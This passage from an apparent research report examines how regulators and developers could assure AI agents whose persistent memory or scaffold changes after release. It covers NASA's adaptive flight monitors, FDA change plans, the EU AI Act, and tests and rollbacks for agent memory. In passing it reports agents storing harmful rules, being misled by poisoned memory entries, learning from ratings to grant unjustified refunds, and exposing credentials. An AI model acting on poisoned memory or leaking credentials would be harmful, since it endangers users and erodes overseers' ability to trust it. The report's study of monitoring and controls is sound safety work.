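However, when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the −1.5 setting without resetting the networks, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed commands even better, but its stability margin at high frequencies fell. Bosworth explains that the networks learned only from the tracking error and had no measurement of the stability margin. The service agent in Shao's experiment had the same weakness, because it learned from customers' ratings and had no measurement of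 whether a refund was justified.

NASA limited the learning by giving each weight a maximum and a minimum. The networks also ignored small errors, with thresholds set 20% above the errors produced by flying an undamaged aircraft fairly aggressively in a simulator. A comparable rule for the maintenance assistant would be to save a correction only after several planners had made it.

The networks ran on one research computer with no backup, so the engineers' main concern was that a fault would suddenly drive a control surface to its limit and hold it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how they guarded against this. The original monitor ran on the flight control computers and switched back to the conventional control system if the aircraft left a declared envelope, which included altitudes from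 15,000 to 35,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.55 to 0.95. In simulation this was too slow. After one such fault, the monitor reacted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which tracks the networks' commands with a slowly moving window. Commands can change at full speed inside the window. If a command stays against the edge, the limiter restricts it and signals the networks to stop learning. If this continues for a quarter of a second, or a tenth of a second in pitch, the conventional system takes over. With the limiter, the same simulated fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. Larson and colleagues tested the limiter by inserting a fault at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 simulations. They did not fly conditions in which the loads exceeded 80% of the design limit unless further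 analysis cleared them.

The design is attractive for agents because the monitors worked without any information about what the networks had learned. They ran on separate computers that the networks couldn't modify, and they had a safe fallback. The maintenance assistant also has a fallback, because its developer tested it with an empty memory, but it has no obvious danger signal. A monitor can easily detect a control surface that moves too far for too long, but it would need to check the three-day limit to distinguish the plan to defer the smoke detector from any other plan.

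### The assumption behind the standards

The F-15 was a research aircraft, and its learning system never had to pass civil certification. Jacklin (2008) reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that no truly adaptive controller had reached commercial use after five decades of research, and attributed this to the certification process. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues knew of none in commercial aircraft.

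In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a contractor report for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) argue that adaptive systems are hard to certify because the current civil process requires developers to specify a system's correct behaviour completely and verify it before operation. Developers cannot readily do this if the behaviour will later change. They find serious barriers to deploying adaptive software and identify gaps for each type of algorithm. In a conference paper from the same year, they are somewhat more hopeful and propose mitigation strategies that might overcome the problem.

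Another research report, *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* by Wilkinson and colleagues, finds the same assumption in the testing methods of DO-178C. A tester takes a requirement, works out the correct output for a given input, and compares it with what the software produces. With a learning system, the report points out, the tester may not know what output to expect, because it depends on a learned state that nobody can observe directly. People can at least read an agent's memory, but a tester who finds Monday's rule there still doesn't know from that what the assistant will do with a smoke detector.

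This assumption is about behaviour and would cause the same trouble whether a system stored its experience in weights or in sentences. Wilkinson and colleagues also define an adaptive system by its behaviour, as one that changes in response to active feedback to achieve a goal. The maintenance assistant fits this definition because a planner's correction is feedback. EASA later defined "adaptivity" in much the same words but distinguishes it from learning, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues write that adaptive systems "learn as they execute".

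Newer work on machine learning bases its definition on parameters. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a static model as one whose parameter values and architecture stay the same after offline learning, and adds that it does not continue to learn in use. For the simple networks the report covers, which have no memory of earlier inputs, this definition agrees with the older one, which is based on behaviour. The history of adaptive control suggests that the older definition is the better guide to what makes a system hard to certify.

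Wilkinson and colleagues believe that developers could certify some adaptive systems without major changes to the rules. The developer would restrict each learned parameter to a range that can be verified, monitor it in flight, switch to a fallback if it leaves the range, and rely more on mathematical proof than on testing. Verification would also require dividing all possible learned states into a manageable number of groups, and no technique for doing this existed when they wrote. They left some kinds of learning out of their worked example because these seemed extremely difficult to model. One was reflection, in which a program inspects and modifies itself, as a self-modifying scaffold does.

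Retrieval from checked documents is therefore closest to data, and a few structured notes could count as state. Free-text memory that an agent writes from experience counts as learning, because it creates the problem that has kept adaptive controllers out of commercial aircraft. No approved route exists for learning, so the table gives the conditions NASA used for research flights.

| Class and its conditions | Session context | Retrieval | Persistent memory | Self-modifying scaffold |
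|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State:** declared range, known update rule, bounded error | Partly: its length has a limit, but its errors have no bound | Not applicable: the operator changes the documents | Only for notes in fixed fields, such as whether a hangar has a jack | No |
| **Data:** quality checks before loading, and a reader tested on every kind of entry | No: nobody checks messages before the model reads them | The documents can meet it, but the model that reads them can't | No: even if people reviewed every note, the model would still fail as a reader | No: the agent changes instructions and code as well as data |
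| **User-modifiable software:** a single means of change, and a part that changes can't disturb | Only if a separate program enforces the safety limits | Only with such a program and control over who edits the documents | Only with such a program and no other way to alter the notes | Only if the agent can't alter that program or change itself by other means |
| **Learning:** limits on what the system learns, an outside monitor, a tested fallback | Partly: clearing the context is an easy fallback, but limiting what the model learns from it is hard | Not applicable: the change doesn't come from the agent's experience | Partly: a monitor and an empty memory are possible, but nobody can yet set verifiable limits on free text | Partly, if the monitor and the original scaffold are out of the agent's reach; otherwise no |

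## Rules for medical devices and AI models that change after release

No authority has approved a learning controller for commercial aircraft, but medical regulators have a procedure for devices that learn in use. In the United States, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in its original application. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The European AI Act contains a similar exemption.

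To test whether such rules cover an agent's memory, suppose a hospital uses an agent to advise nurses on when to repeat blood tests. On Monday a nurse tells it that a slightly low potassium result can wait for the morning round. This is right for that patient, but the agent stores the rule without the patient's details. On Friday it applies the rule to a patient who takes digoxin, a heart drug that is more likely to cause dangerous heart rhythms when potassium is low. As with the airline's assistant, the weights are the same on both days and the memory differs by one line.

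### Locked and adaptive software

FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and "does not change with use". An adaptive algorithm "changes its behavior using a defined learning process". Nearly all the AI devices that FDA had authorised by then were locked.

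FDA describes adaptation as two stages. First, the algorithm learns how to change its behaviour, for example from new cases in a training database. The update happens when the new version goes into use, after which the same inputs may produce different outputs. In the hospital agent, these stages are seconds apart, because the agent learns when it writes a rule and the update takes effect as soon as the scaffold can retrieve the rule.

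Neither definition mentions weights. Under FDA's test, the agent is adaptive because it answers the same question about potassium differently on Monday and Friday. A manufacturer could reply that the memory is part of the input, as an applicant in aviation might. But FDA gives a *static* look-up table as one example of a locked algorithm, which suggests that a table the device adds rows to would not be locked.

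The distinction also works badly for language models because their outputs can vary by chance. Even with an empty memory, a model may answer the same question differently twice, in which case it fails the first half of the definition of "locked" without having learned anything.

FDA also sorted changes by whether they affect performance, inputs or intended use. Retraining a program to find more breast lesions affects its performance, and adding blood-oxygen readings to a heart-rhythm detector affects its inputs. Turning a diagnostic aid into a tool that gives a definitive diagnosis affects its intended use. The nurse's rule changes performance and makes it worse for the digoxin patient.

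### Changes approved in advance

Congress wrote the change plan into law in December 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to prepare one. The current version, which FDA issued in August 2025, has the same three parts. Its recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

Without a plan, the manufacturer of a typical moderate-risk device needs a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. Devices that need full premarket approval have a lower threshold, generally any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Both tests depend on what a change does, so a change that leaves the weights the same can still require a submission.

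The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

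The manufacturer must state whether software will make each change automatically, which FDA also calls "continuous learning", or whether a person will take part. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but warns that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of updates. The plan must also distinguish changes that reach every device from local ones, which might adapt a device to one clinic or even one patient. The manufacturer explains which conditions call for local changes. Updates may be yearly or continuous.

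A manufacturer that releases an updated device after it misses the plan's pass mark has departed from the plan, which generally makes the device illegal to sell. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

Another provision guards against gradual decline. Many manufacturers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA authorised before any changes were made under that plan. A competitor using the hospital agent for comparison would therefore have to match the agent as FDA first authorised it, however its memories had since changed it. The changed version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

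### A plan for the hospital agent

It is unclear whether the guidance covers an agent's memory. FDA explains automatic changes as modifications to the AI model, and one of the protocol's four parts concerns retraining. A manufacturer could argue that the guidance does not cover the agent's notes because they do not change the model.

That argument would not help the manufacturer much. In aviation, an applicant gains by denying that a memory is learning, because EASA excludes online learning. Under the FDA's rules, the change plan permits changes, and changes outside it still require a new submission if they could significantly affect safety. The manufacturer would do better to call the note a planned modification and ask the FDA to authorise it. The statute allows this because it covers changes to a device, whether or not they change a model.

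The manufacturer could also argue that a note is not a modification, because FDA authorised an agent with a memory and an agent that uses its memory is working as designed. This reading is reasonable, and it would spare the hospital a regulatory filing for every conversation. But FDA would then have to rely entirely on its original review to establish that the agent stays safe with any memory nurses might give it, which a developer cannot test.

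The content of a plan depends on the kind of memory. "The agent may record the time of each ward's morning round" is specific, local and easy to verify, while "The agent may store what nurses teach it" is only local. A manufacturer could make the second plan more credible by requiring each new rule to pass a check before it takes effect. For example, the system could rerun 400 patient cases with the rule in memory and reject the rule if it delayed any urgent test. This check would catch the nurse's rule only if someone had thought to include a patient on digoxin among the cases.

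Scaffold changes divide in a similar way. A manufacturer that plans to add a dosage calculator next year can name the calculator in the description of modifications and say how it will test it. The manufacturer can't name a tool that the agent will later write for itself. At most it could specify what such a tool may do, and test each one the same way before the agent uses it.

A plan also cannot cover changes that take a device outside its intended use. If nurses taught the agent enough about medication that it began recommending doses, the manufacturer would need a new submission even if every recommendation were correct.

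### Generative devices

On 18 August 2026, FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA states on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

The paper describes change after release more broadly than the earlier guidance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA recognises that such devices may change through updates to the model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, orchestration logic (the code that coordinates the steps) or user interface. Apart from the interface, the list is close to what this report calls the configuration. It does not include persistent memory, but a regulator who counts a new retrieval strategy as a change could hardly ignore new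 content that the device can retrieve.

A device's function can also change without an update. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes FDA's concern that a long conversation with a patient may begin by giving information and end by directing the patient to act. FDA is therefore looking at how to assess risk over realistic conversations. This shift concerns the device's intended use and arises from the session context alone, even if the device retains nothing afterwards.

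The FDA is considering an assessment of a device's competence, modelled on how doctors qualify. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a manufacturer would first run the device through standard tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for instance by running the device alongside real care without letting it affect patients. Periodic re-evaluation would follow.

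The comparison with doctors makes a stronger case for agent memory than the distinction between locked and adaptive models does. Doctors learn from their patients, and hospitals want them to, but nobody re-examines a doctor after every patient. However, examiners can assume a great deal about doctors that they can't assume about agents. For example, a doctor who learned in one case that a potassium test could wait would probably remember that the patient was otherwise healthy, and would know why that mattered.

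Current quality rules also create a timing problem. Lenz points out that they require verification after release when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. The nurse's rule is an example of this, because no engineer decided to change anything and so the manufacturer had no occasion to run a test. Lenz suggests that change plans could help, and notes that FDA may also have to revise the quality rules.

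Lawyers disagree about how much FDA can do under existing law. Lenz thinks that the ideas for assessment before release fit existing processes but that those for monitoring afterwards may need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute. It also notes that FDA leaves out the terms "locked" and "adaptive". FDA may have dropped the distinction or may not have decided how it applies. Either way, a manufacturer can no longer count on "locked" as a safe category.

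There are few precedents for regulating generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA has given two chest X-ray tools "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Both tools draft reports for a radiologist to check. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice.

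### "Continue to learn" in the AI Act

The European AI Act covers change after release in its definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (Article 3(1)). The word "may" means that a system can meet the definition without adapting. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". Like the FDA's 2019 paper, both passages refer to changes in the system rather than the model, and neither mentions parameters.

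The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition go a little further, describing adaptiveness as a change in the system's behaviour, after which the same inputs may give different results. This is close to the behaviour reading.

Two of the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply specifically to those that "continue to learn" after release. Under Article 15(4), providers of these systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence "input for future operations" (feedback loops). Providers of high-risk systems must normally repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

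The Act does not define learning. Recital 128, which explains the exemption, puts the word in quotation marks and describes it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The hospital agent does this when it stores the nurse's rule and later uses it to schedule tests. The description of feedback loops in Article 15(4) fits a memory even better than it fits weights. If the agent stores Friday's advice about the digoxin patient as an example and retrieves it next week, the output itself has become input for a future operation.

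There are two arguments for reading "continue to learn" more narrowly. The first is that Recital 128 also refers to changes in "the algorithm", and an engineer would say that adding a row to a database doesn't change the algorithm. This argument carries some weight, but lawmakers explained "learn" by its effect on functions and could easily have written "parameters" instead. The second is that the broad meaning might cover too much, since a program that remembers a user's preferred language has automatically adapted how it carries out a function. Asking whether the memory affects anything the Act regulates, such as accuracy, can resolve this problem. The better interpretation is that "continue to learn" covers an agent's persistent memory, at least when the agent writes that memory from experience and uses it to make decisions.

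This has a limited effect on whether a repeat assessment is needed, because Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A planned change is therefore not substantial, whether or not it counts as learning. An unplanned change to memory or scaffold could be substantial under either reading if it made the system less accurate than the Act requires.

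The harder problem is how precisely the provider has to foresee a change. The maker of the hospital agent foresaw that nurses would teach it rules, but not that the agent would apply one of them to a patient on digoxin. If general foresight is enough, a provider can exempt almost any change by mentioning it in the documentation, but if the provider has to foresee each rule, no free-text memory can qualify. Article 43(4) offers a middle option, because it requires the provider to predetermine changes to the system "and its performance". A provider could leave the wording of future notes open but commit to limits on how much they may change the error rate, which it would then need to measure as the memory grew.

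Under Article 25 of the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. It would be strange if a nurse could shift those duties to the hospital by correcting the agent in conversation, and a court would probably attribute the agent's note to the product. It is less clear whether the hospital would take over the duties if it rewrote the agent's standing instructions or gave the agent a new tool.

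None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. For aircraft, lawmakers left most of the detail to EASA's rules.

### One third of the training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the language models inside agents. Providers of these models have had duties since 2 August 2025. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* notes that a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself, but the Act does not specify the conditions.

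The Commission addressed this in July 2025 in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the Commission decides this case by case but generally presumes a significant change when

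C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computing power used to train the modification and C_orig the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

For a change of memory or scaffold, C_mod is zero, because nobody trains anything. Writing a note does use some computing power. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to process 1,000 tokens. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Even if the Commission counted note-taking as training, the agent would have to write 50 billion notes of 1,000 tokens each to reach the threshold, which would take more than two million years at fifty notes a day.

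Changes that use no training compute can still be large, as GPT-4o's saved puzzle program and Shao's rearranged workflow showed. The criterion also misses small amounts of retraining. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make a model recommend crimes, yet those examples are a tiny fraction of its original training data. The criterion therefore doesn't follow the parameter reading either, although it is the only rule here that depends on training. It measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes.

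The compute criterion makes more sense given its purpose, which is to decide who has to supply the documentation that the Act requires of a model's provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a modifier's duties are limited to the modification, so a hospital that added a memory would have no training run to document. The threshold also applies only to outside modifiers. When the original developer continues to train its model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much computing power the developer uses.

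Compute is only an indication of a significant change in capabilities, so someone could still argue that a scaffold brings one about. But the guidelines concern changes to models, and the Act treats a model combined with other components as a system, so a new memory or scaffold changes the system. If the system is high-risk, Article 3(23) applies. If it isn't, a large change to its memory or scaffold may trigger no new assessment under the Act except through the duties of the model's developer.

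### When developers assess a model again

Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with those duties by following the Commission's Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code requires them to update their risk report on a model when they have reason to think that the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has been given access to more tools or because the way other systems use it has materially changed. Under the Code, evaluators should also test a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, so the Code takes scaffolding into account, unlike the compute criterion.

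The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers more than new weights. OpenAI commits to assess any agentic system that substantially extends what its models can do. It also commits to reassess an existing model when a significant change in its deployment, such as a major new feature, means the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. Giving an agent persistent memory for the first time could trigger an assessment. The agent's later entries in that memory would not, unless OpenAI noticed that they had undermined the earlier findings.

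Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a different kind of trigger. It required a full assessment when a model had become much more capable on automated tests, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its capabilities, such as better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. Anthropic measured these methods in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. It has since rewritten the policy around periodic risk reports.

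| Rule | What the trigger depends on | A rule the agent saves | A tool the developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, no change plan | Safety, effectiveness and intended use | Only if it counts as a modification and could significantly affect safety | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or changes the intended use |
| FDA, with a change plan | Whether the change follows the plan | No, if the plan covers such rules and their tests | No, if the plan names it and it passes its tests |
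| AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance, intended purpose and whether the provider planned the change | Only if unplanned and harmful to compliance or outside the purpose | The same |
| Commission guidelines on models | Significant change, presumed from training compute | No | No, as far as compute goes |
| Code of Practice | Whether the case for acceptable risk still holds | Only if it undermines that case | Yes, if it materially changes what the model can do |
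| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Capability and conditions of deployment | Not by itself | Yes, if significant |

Most of these triggers require somebody to notice a change and judge its importance. This works for a new tool, which an engineer builds and a manager approves, but it works poorly for a memory that gains fifty notes a day, when no single note seems important and nobody at the developer reads them. A fixed date for reassessment avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. The Code also sets fixed dates, with a fresh report due every six months on a developer's most capable models. But developers can skip a report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, and a developer who looked only at the weights might conclude that they hadn't.

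Six months is also a long time for an agent that learns from every conversation. A hospital agent could change as abruptly as Shao's customer-service agent did, and the developer might not examine it for months.

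## Methods for assuring a system whose memory changes

To avoid waiting six months to find out that an agent has changed, a developer can prevent the change, limit it, test for it more often or monitor its effects. Each method makes memory somewhat less useful, and several exist only as proposals.

### How a small risk accumulates

Suppose each interaction has an independent 1% chance of storing a harmful rule, and the rule stays in memory until somebody removes it. The chance that the memory contains at least one harmful rule after 300 interactions is

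1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A maintenance assistant that handles fifty interactions a day and saves one note from each would reach this 95% in six days. A test that resets the memory before every case would show 1%, however many cases it included, because the rules would never accumulate.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what controls can achieve. If the memory keeps only the L most recent notes, and a reviewer catches a share r of the harmful rules, the chance becomes

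1 − (1 − 0.01(1 − r))ᴸ

| Control | Chance of at least one harmful rule after 300 interactions |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The memory keeps only the last 50 notes | 39% |
| A reviewer catches nine harmful rules in ten | 26% |
| Both | 5% |

An agent that keeps only its last 50 notes forgets everything after a day, so it would lose Tuesday's note about the missing jack by Thursday. The 1% figure is invented. A stored rule does harm only when the scaffold retrieves it in the wrong case. Errors are also probably not independent in agents that copy their own past mistakes, as Xiong's did.

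### Freezing the whole configuration

Freezing only the weights leaves the prompts, tools, documents and memory free to change. A developer can freeze these too by fixing the prompts and the retrieval index and clearing the memory after every session. Each part needs a version identifier, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. An airline could check the hashes every morning against the list its regulator approved.

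The list has to include parts that the airline doesn't control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often build on language models owned by others, who may update them without notice. The airline would need its own copy of the model, or a supplier that keeps the approved version available. It would also have to copy any linked web page into the index, since an outsider changed the agent Ash's behaviour by editing a document that Ash had only linked to. Clearing the memory must also stop background programs.

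Freezing a memory seems to reduce the agent's usefulness much less when the memory is already well stocked than when it is empty. Zhang's agent kept most of its average benefit with a memory built beforehand and then frozen.

An empty memory doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models memories that mixed correct entries with subtly misleading ones. They tested the models on 108 requests for advice, on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 tasks that required tools. On the first round of advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 67.0% of cases with the memory and 27.3% without it. On the tool tasks, however, the small model Qwen3-32B acted unsafely about as often without the memory (78.3% of cases) as with it (77.1%).

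### Bounding what the agent may store

A developer who wants a system to do some learning in service can limit the form of what it stores. The tightest limit replaces free text with typed fields that accept only a number, a date or a value from a list. With one yes-or-no field for the jack in each of 20 hangars, the fields have about a million possible combinations of values. But if ordinary program code shows the model only the field for the hangar in question, a tester needs to test only two values per hangar, or 40 in all. Such a memory could not store Monday's rule, but it also could not store the correct version, that a broken reading light can wait.

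Limits on the size and age of an agent's memory leave the agent free to write what it likes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that such limits help. It compared eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, where nobody attacked the agents. As the history grew, designs that kept notes for longer and searched them widely reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, counting only violations that the memory had caused. The rate for a design that favoured recent notes stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. These rates apply to the chosen test questions and are a poor guide to everyday use. The designs also differed in more than how long they kept notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an expiry date.

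The same experiment supports storing original wording instead of summaries. In one case, an agent's memory recorded two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which appeared in neither original email.

A person who had to approve each new note could catch Monday's rule if they noticed the missing condition. The simulated reviewer in Xiong's study never made a mistake, but real reviewers get tired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight, because users who see many requests start approving them without checking them. Reviewing fifty notes a day at two minutes each would take an engineer an hour and forty minutes, so the engineer would probably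 soon spend less time on each note.

Another proposal is to keep facts apart from instructions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative" when an agent stores a passing remark and later treats it as established knowledge. It recommends explicit controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. The airline could apply this advice by letting the assistant record facts without approval, such as that a hangar has no jack, but requiring approval for any instruction. This would reduce the reviewer's work considerably. It's still only a proposal, though, and labelling a sentence as a fact doesn't prevent a language model from acting on it as an instruction.

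Xie and colleagues tested two controls that require fewer resources. One was a prompt that told the model to examine stored content critically. The other added a tool with which the model could correct misleading entries before answering. The table gives the share of unsafe responses in the first round.

| Task and model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt | Correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.0% | 46.0% | 19.0% |
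| Advice, GPT-4o | 88.9% | 72.2% | 58.9% |
| Tool tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 67.5% | 54.2% |
| Tool tasks, GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.9% | 78.3% |

The models could also search the web on the advice questions, so part of the correction tool's large improvement there may have come from looking up the answer. The tool's effect depended on how the agent organised its memory. When Xie and colleagues switched to a more elaborate memory system called A-MEM, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely on 60.2% of the tool tasks without the correction tool and 73.5% with it. Simulated users who praised risky shortcuts also weakened the protection, raising Gemini's unsafe response rate with the tool from 14% to 30% by the third round of advice questions.

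Filters can also remove information that the agent should use. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a stricter policy on recalling memories reduced leaks of private information but also made agents leave out more of what they were allowed to share. A test that counted only leaks would not have detected these omissions.

### Memory contents as part of the operating conditions

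The operational design domain (ODD) should specify what the agent may still store. For a text memory, the ODD could state the language, the maximum number and age of the notes, the permitted topics and who may write them. Ordinary software can check most of these limits. The developer then has to show that the agent behaves acceptably with any memory within them, which is much harder for text than for a camera's brightness range.

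One difficulty is the number of combinations. If the memory holds 1,000 notes and the scaffold retrieves five at a time, there are about eight trillion possible selections, even ignoring their order. Sampling doesn't require testing them all, though. If a developer draws 3,000 cases at random and finds no failure, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of how many cases exist. (The general rule is that n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n.)

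But the guarantee holds only if the sample comes from the same distribution as the memories in service, and nobody can draw such a sample before release. A developer could collect notes during a trial at one airline, but another airline's planners will make different corrections. An applicant could claim the guarantee only for memories like those from the trial, and would then have to check that the memories in service stay similar to them.

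Text also lacks a reliable measure of similarity. If a landing aid works at two levels of brightness, an engineer has some reason to expect it to work at the levels in between. But adding "for reading lights" to Monday's rule turns a dangerous instruction into a correct one, and a program that compares texts might still rate the two versions as nearly identical. A developer therefore can't divide the possible notes into groups of similar ones, test one note from each group and assume that the rest behave the same way.

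### Testing with the memory in place

A developer can test the memories an agent actually develops, rather than predict every possible one, by using the procedure from an experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. They built up an agent's memory from the first part of a stream of interactions, took a snapshot, and ran a fixed set of questions on it. The agent could read the memory but not write to it, so the questions didn't change the memory being tested. They also ran every question without memory and counted a violation only if the agent was safe without memory and unsafe with it. They repeated the whole procedure after every 200 interactions.

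Keeping the questions fixed helps separate changes in the agent from changes in its inputs. When the researchers instead followed an agent through an Enron employee's emails from the months before the energy company collapsed, violations accumulated with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Similarly, an airline that only counted incidents could conclude that its assistant was deteriorating when the cause was a difficult winter.

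They also tested agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with 20 routine programming tasks and up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the notes grew longer. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, so a developer can't assume that a model's result on one platform will hold on another. However, 10% of 20 tasks is only two failures.

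The airline could run such a suite on the maintenance assistant every evening. If one case involved an out-of-stock smoke detector, the assistant would probably fail it on Monday night, and the airline could restore that morning's memory well before Friday. Each case needs repeated runs because outputs vary by chance. A fault that appears 5% of the time has a 64% chance of showing up at least once in 20 runs, and 59 runs raise that chance to 95%.

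Automated grading can also trigger unnecessary rollbacks. In a check of 855 pairs of responses, the language model that graded the office assistants labelled 161 violations as caused by memory, but a human reviewer agreed with only 81 of them. The model missed none, and its errors didn't seem to depend on the length of the history, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact rates. If an airline restored an old memory after every such label, about half of those rollbacks would discard useful notes unnecessarily.

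Restoring a memory is technically simple if the system has kept a copy. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the whole memory at every write and can restore any version by its number. Users can also describe the version they want in ordinary words, but the software picked the intended version in only 20.5% of cases on one set of long conversations and about a third on another. A safety procedure should therefore use version numbers and record which version last passed the tests.

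Su and colleagues also tested whether an agent could answer questions as if it had never seen later information. On the first set of conversations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% after a rollback and 28.9% when it only searched the memory for relevant passages. It scored 2.3% when the researchers left the memory unchanged and told it to disregard later events, which suggests that telling an agent to ignore information is a poor substitute for removing it.

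These scores measure agreement with an earlier memory, and the experiment included no safety test. If the weights are frozen and the copy contains everything that affects the agent, restoring the copy should also bring back the earlier safety behaviour, including refusals such as those Shao's programming agent lost. Nobody has shown this in a running agent, where the copy may be incomplete. Su and colleagues don't try to reverse effects outside the memory, such as a bad plan in the airline's scheduling database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. An operator could cancel a plan this way, but couldn't undo the departure of a flight that has already left with a broken smoke detector.

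### Monitoring in service

EASA also expects monitoring after approval. In Issue 02, it asks applicants to decide which data the system must record and to use the data in a continuous safety assessment, which checks whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. For an agent, the record would need to include each question and answer, the version of the memory behind the answer, and the notes that the scaffold retrieved.

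*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study of standards and interviews with experts, finds that practical aviation guidance for the operational phase is still vague and leaves much to developers and operators. It recommends watching for drift in inputs and outputs, but its own framework is conceptual. It also reports that the FAA assigns extra oversight to "learning AI", through runtime monitoring and continued evaluation in service. Under the FAA's approach, classifying an agent's memory as learning would therefore bring extra oversight, whereas EASA simply excludes such systems and offers no equivalent.

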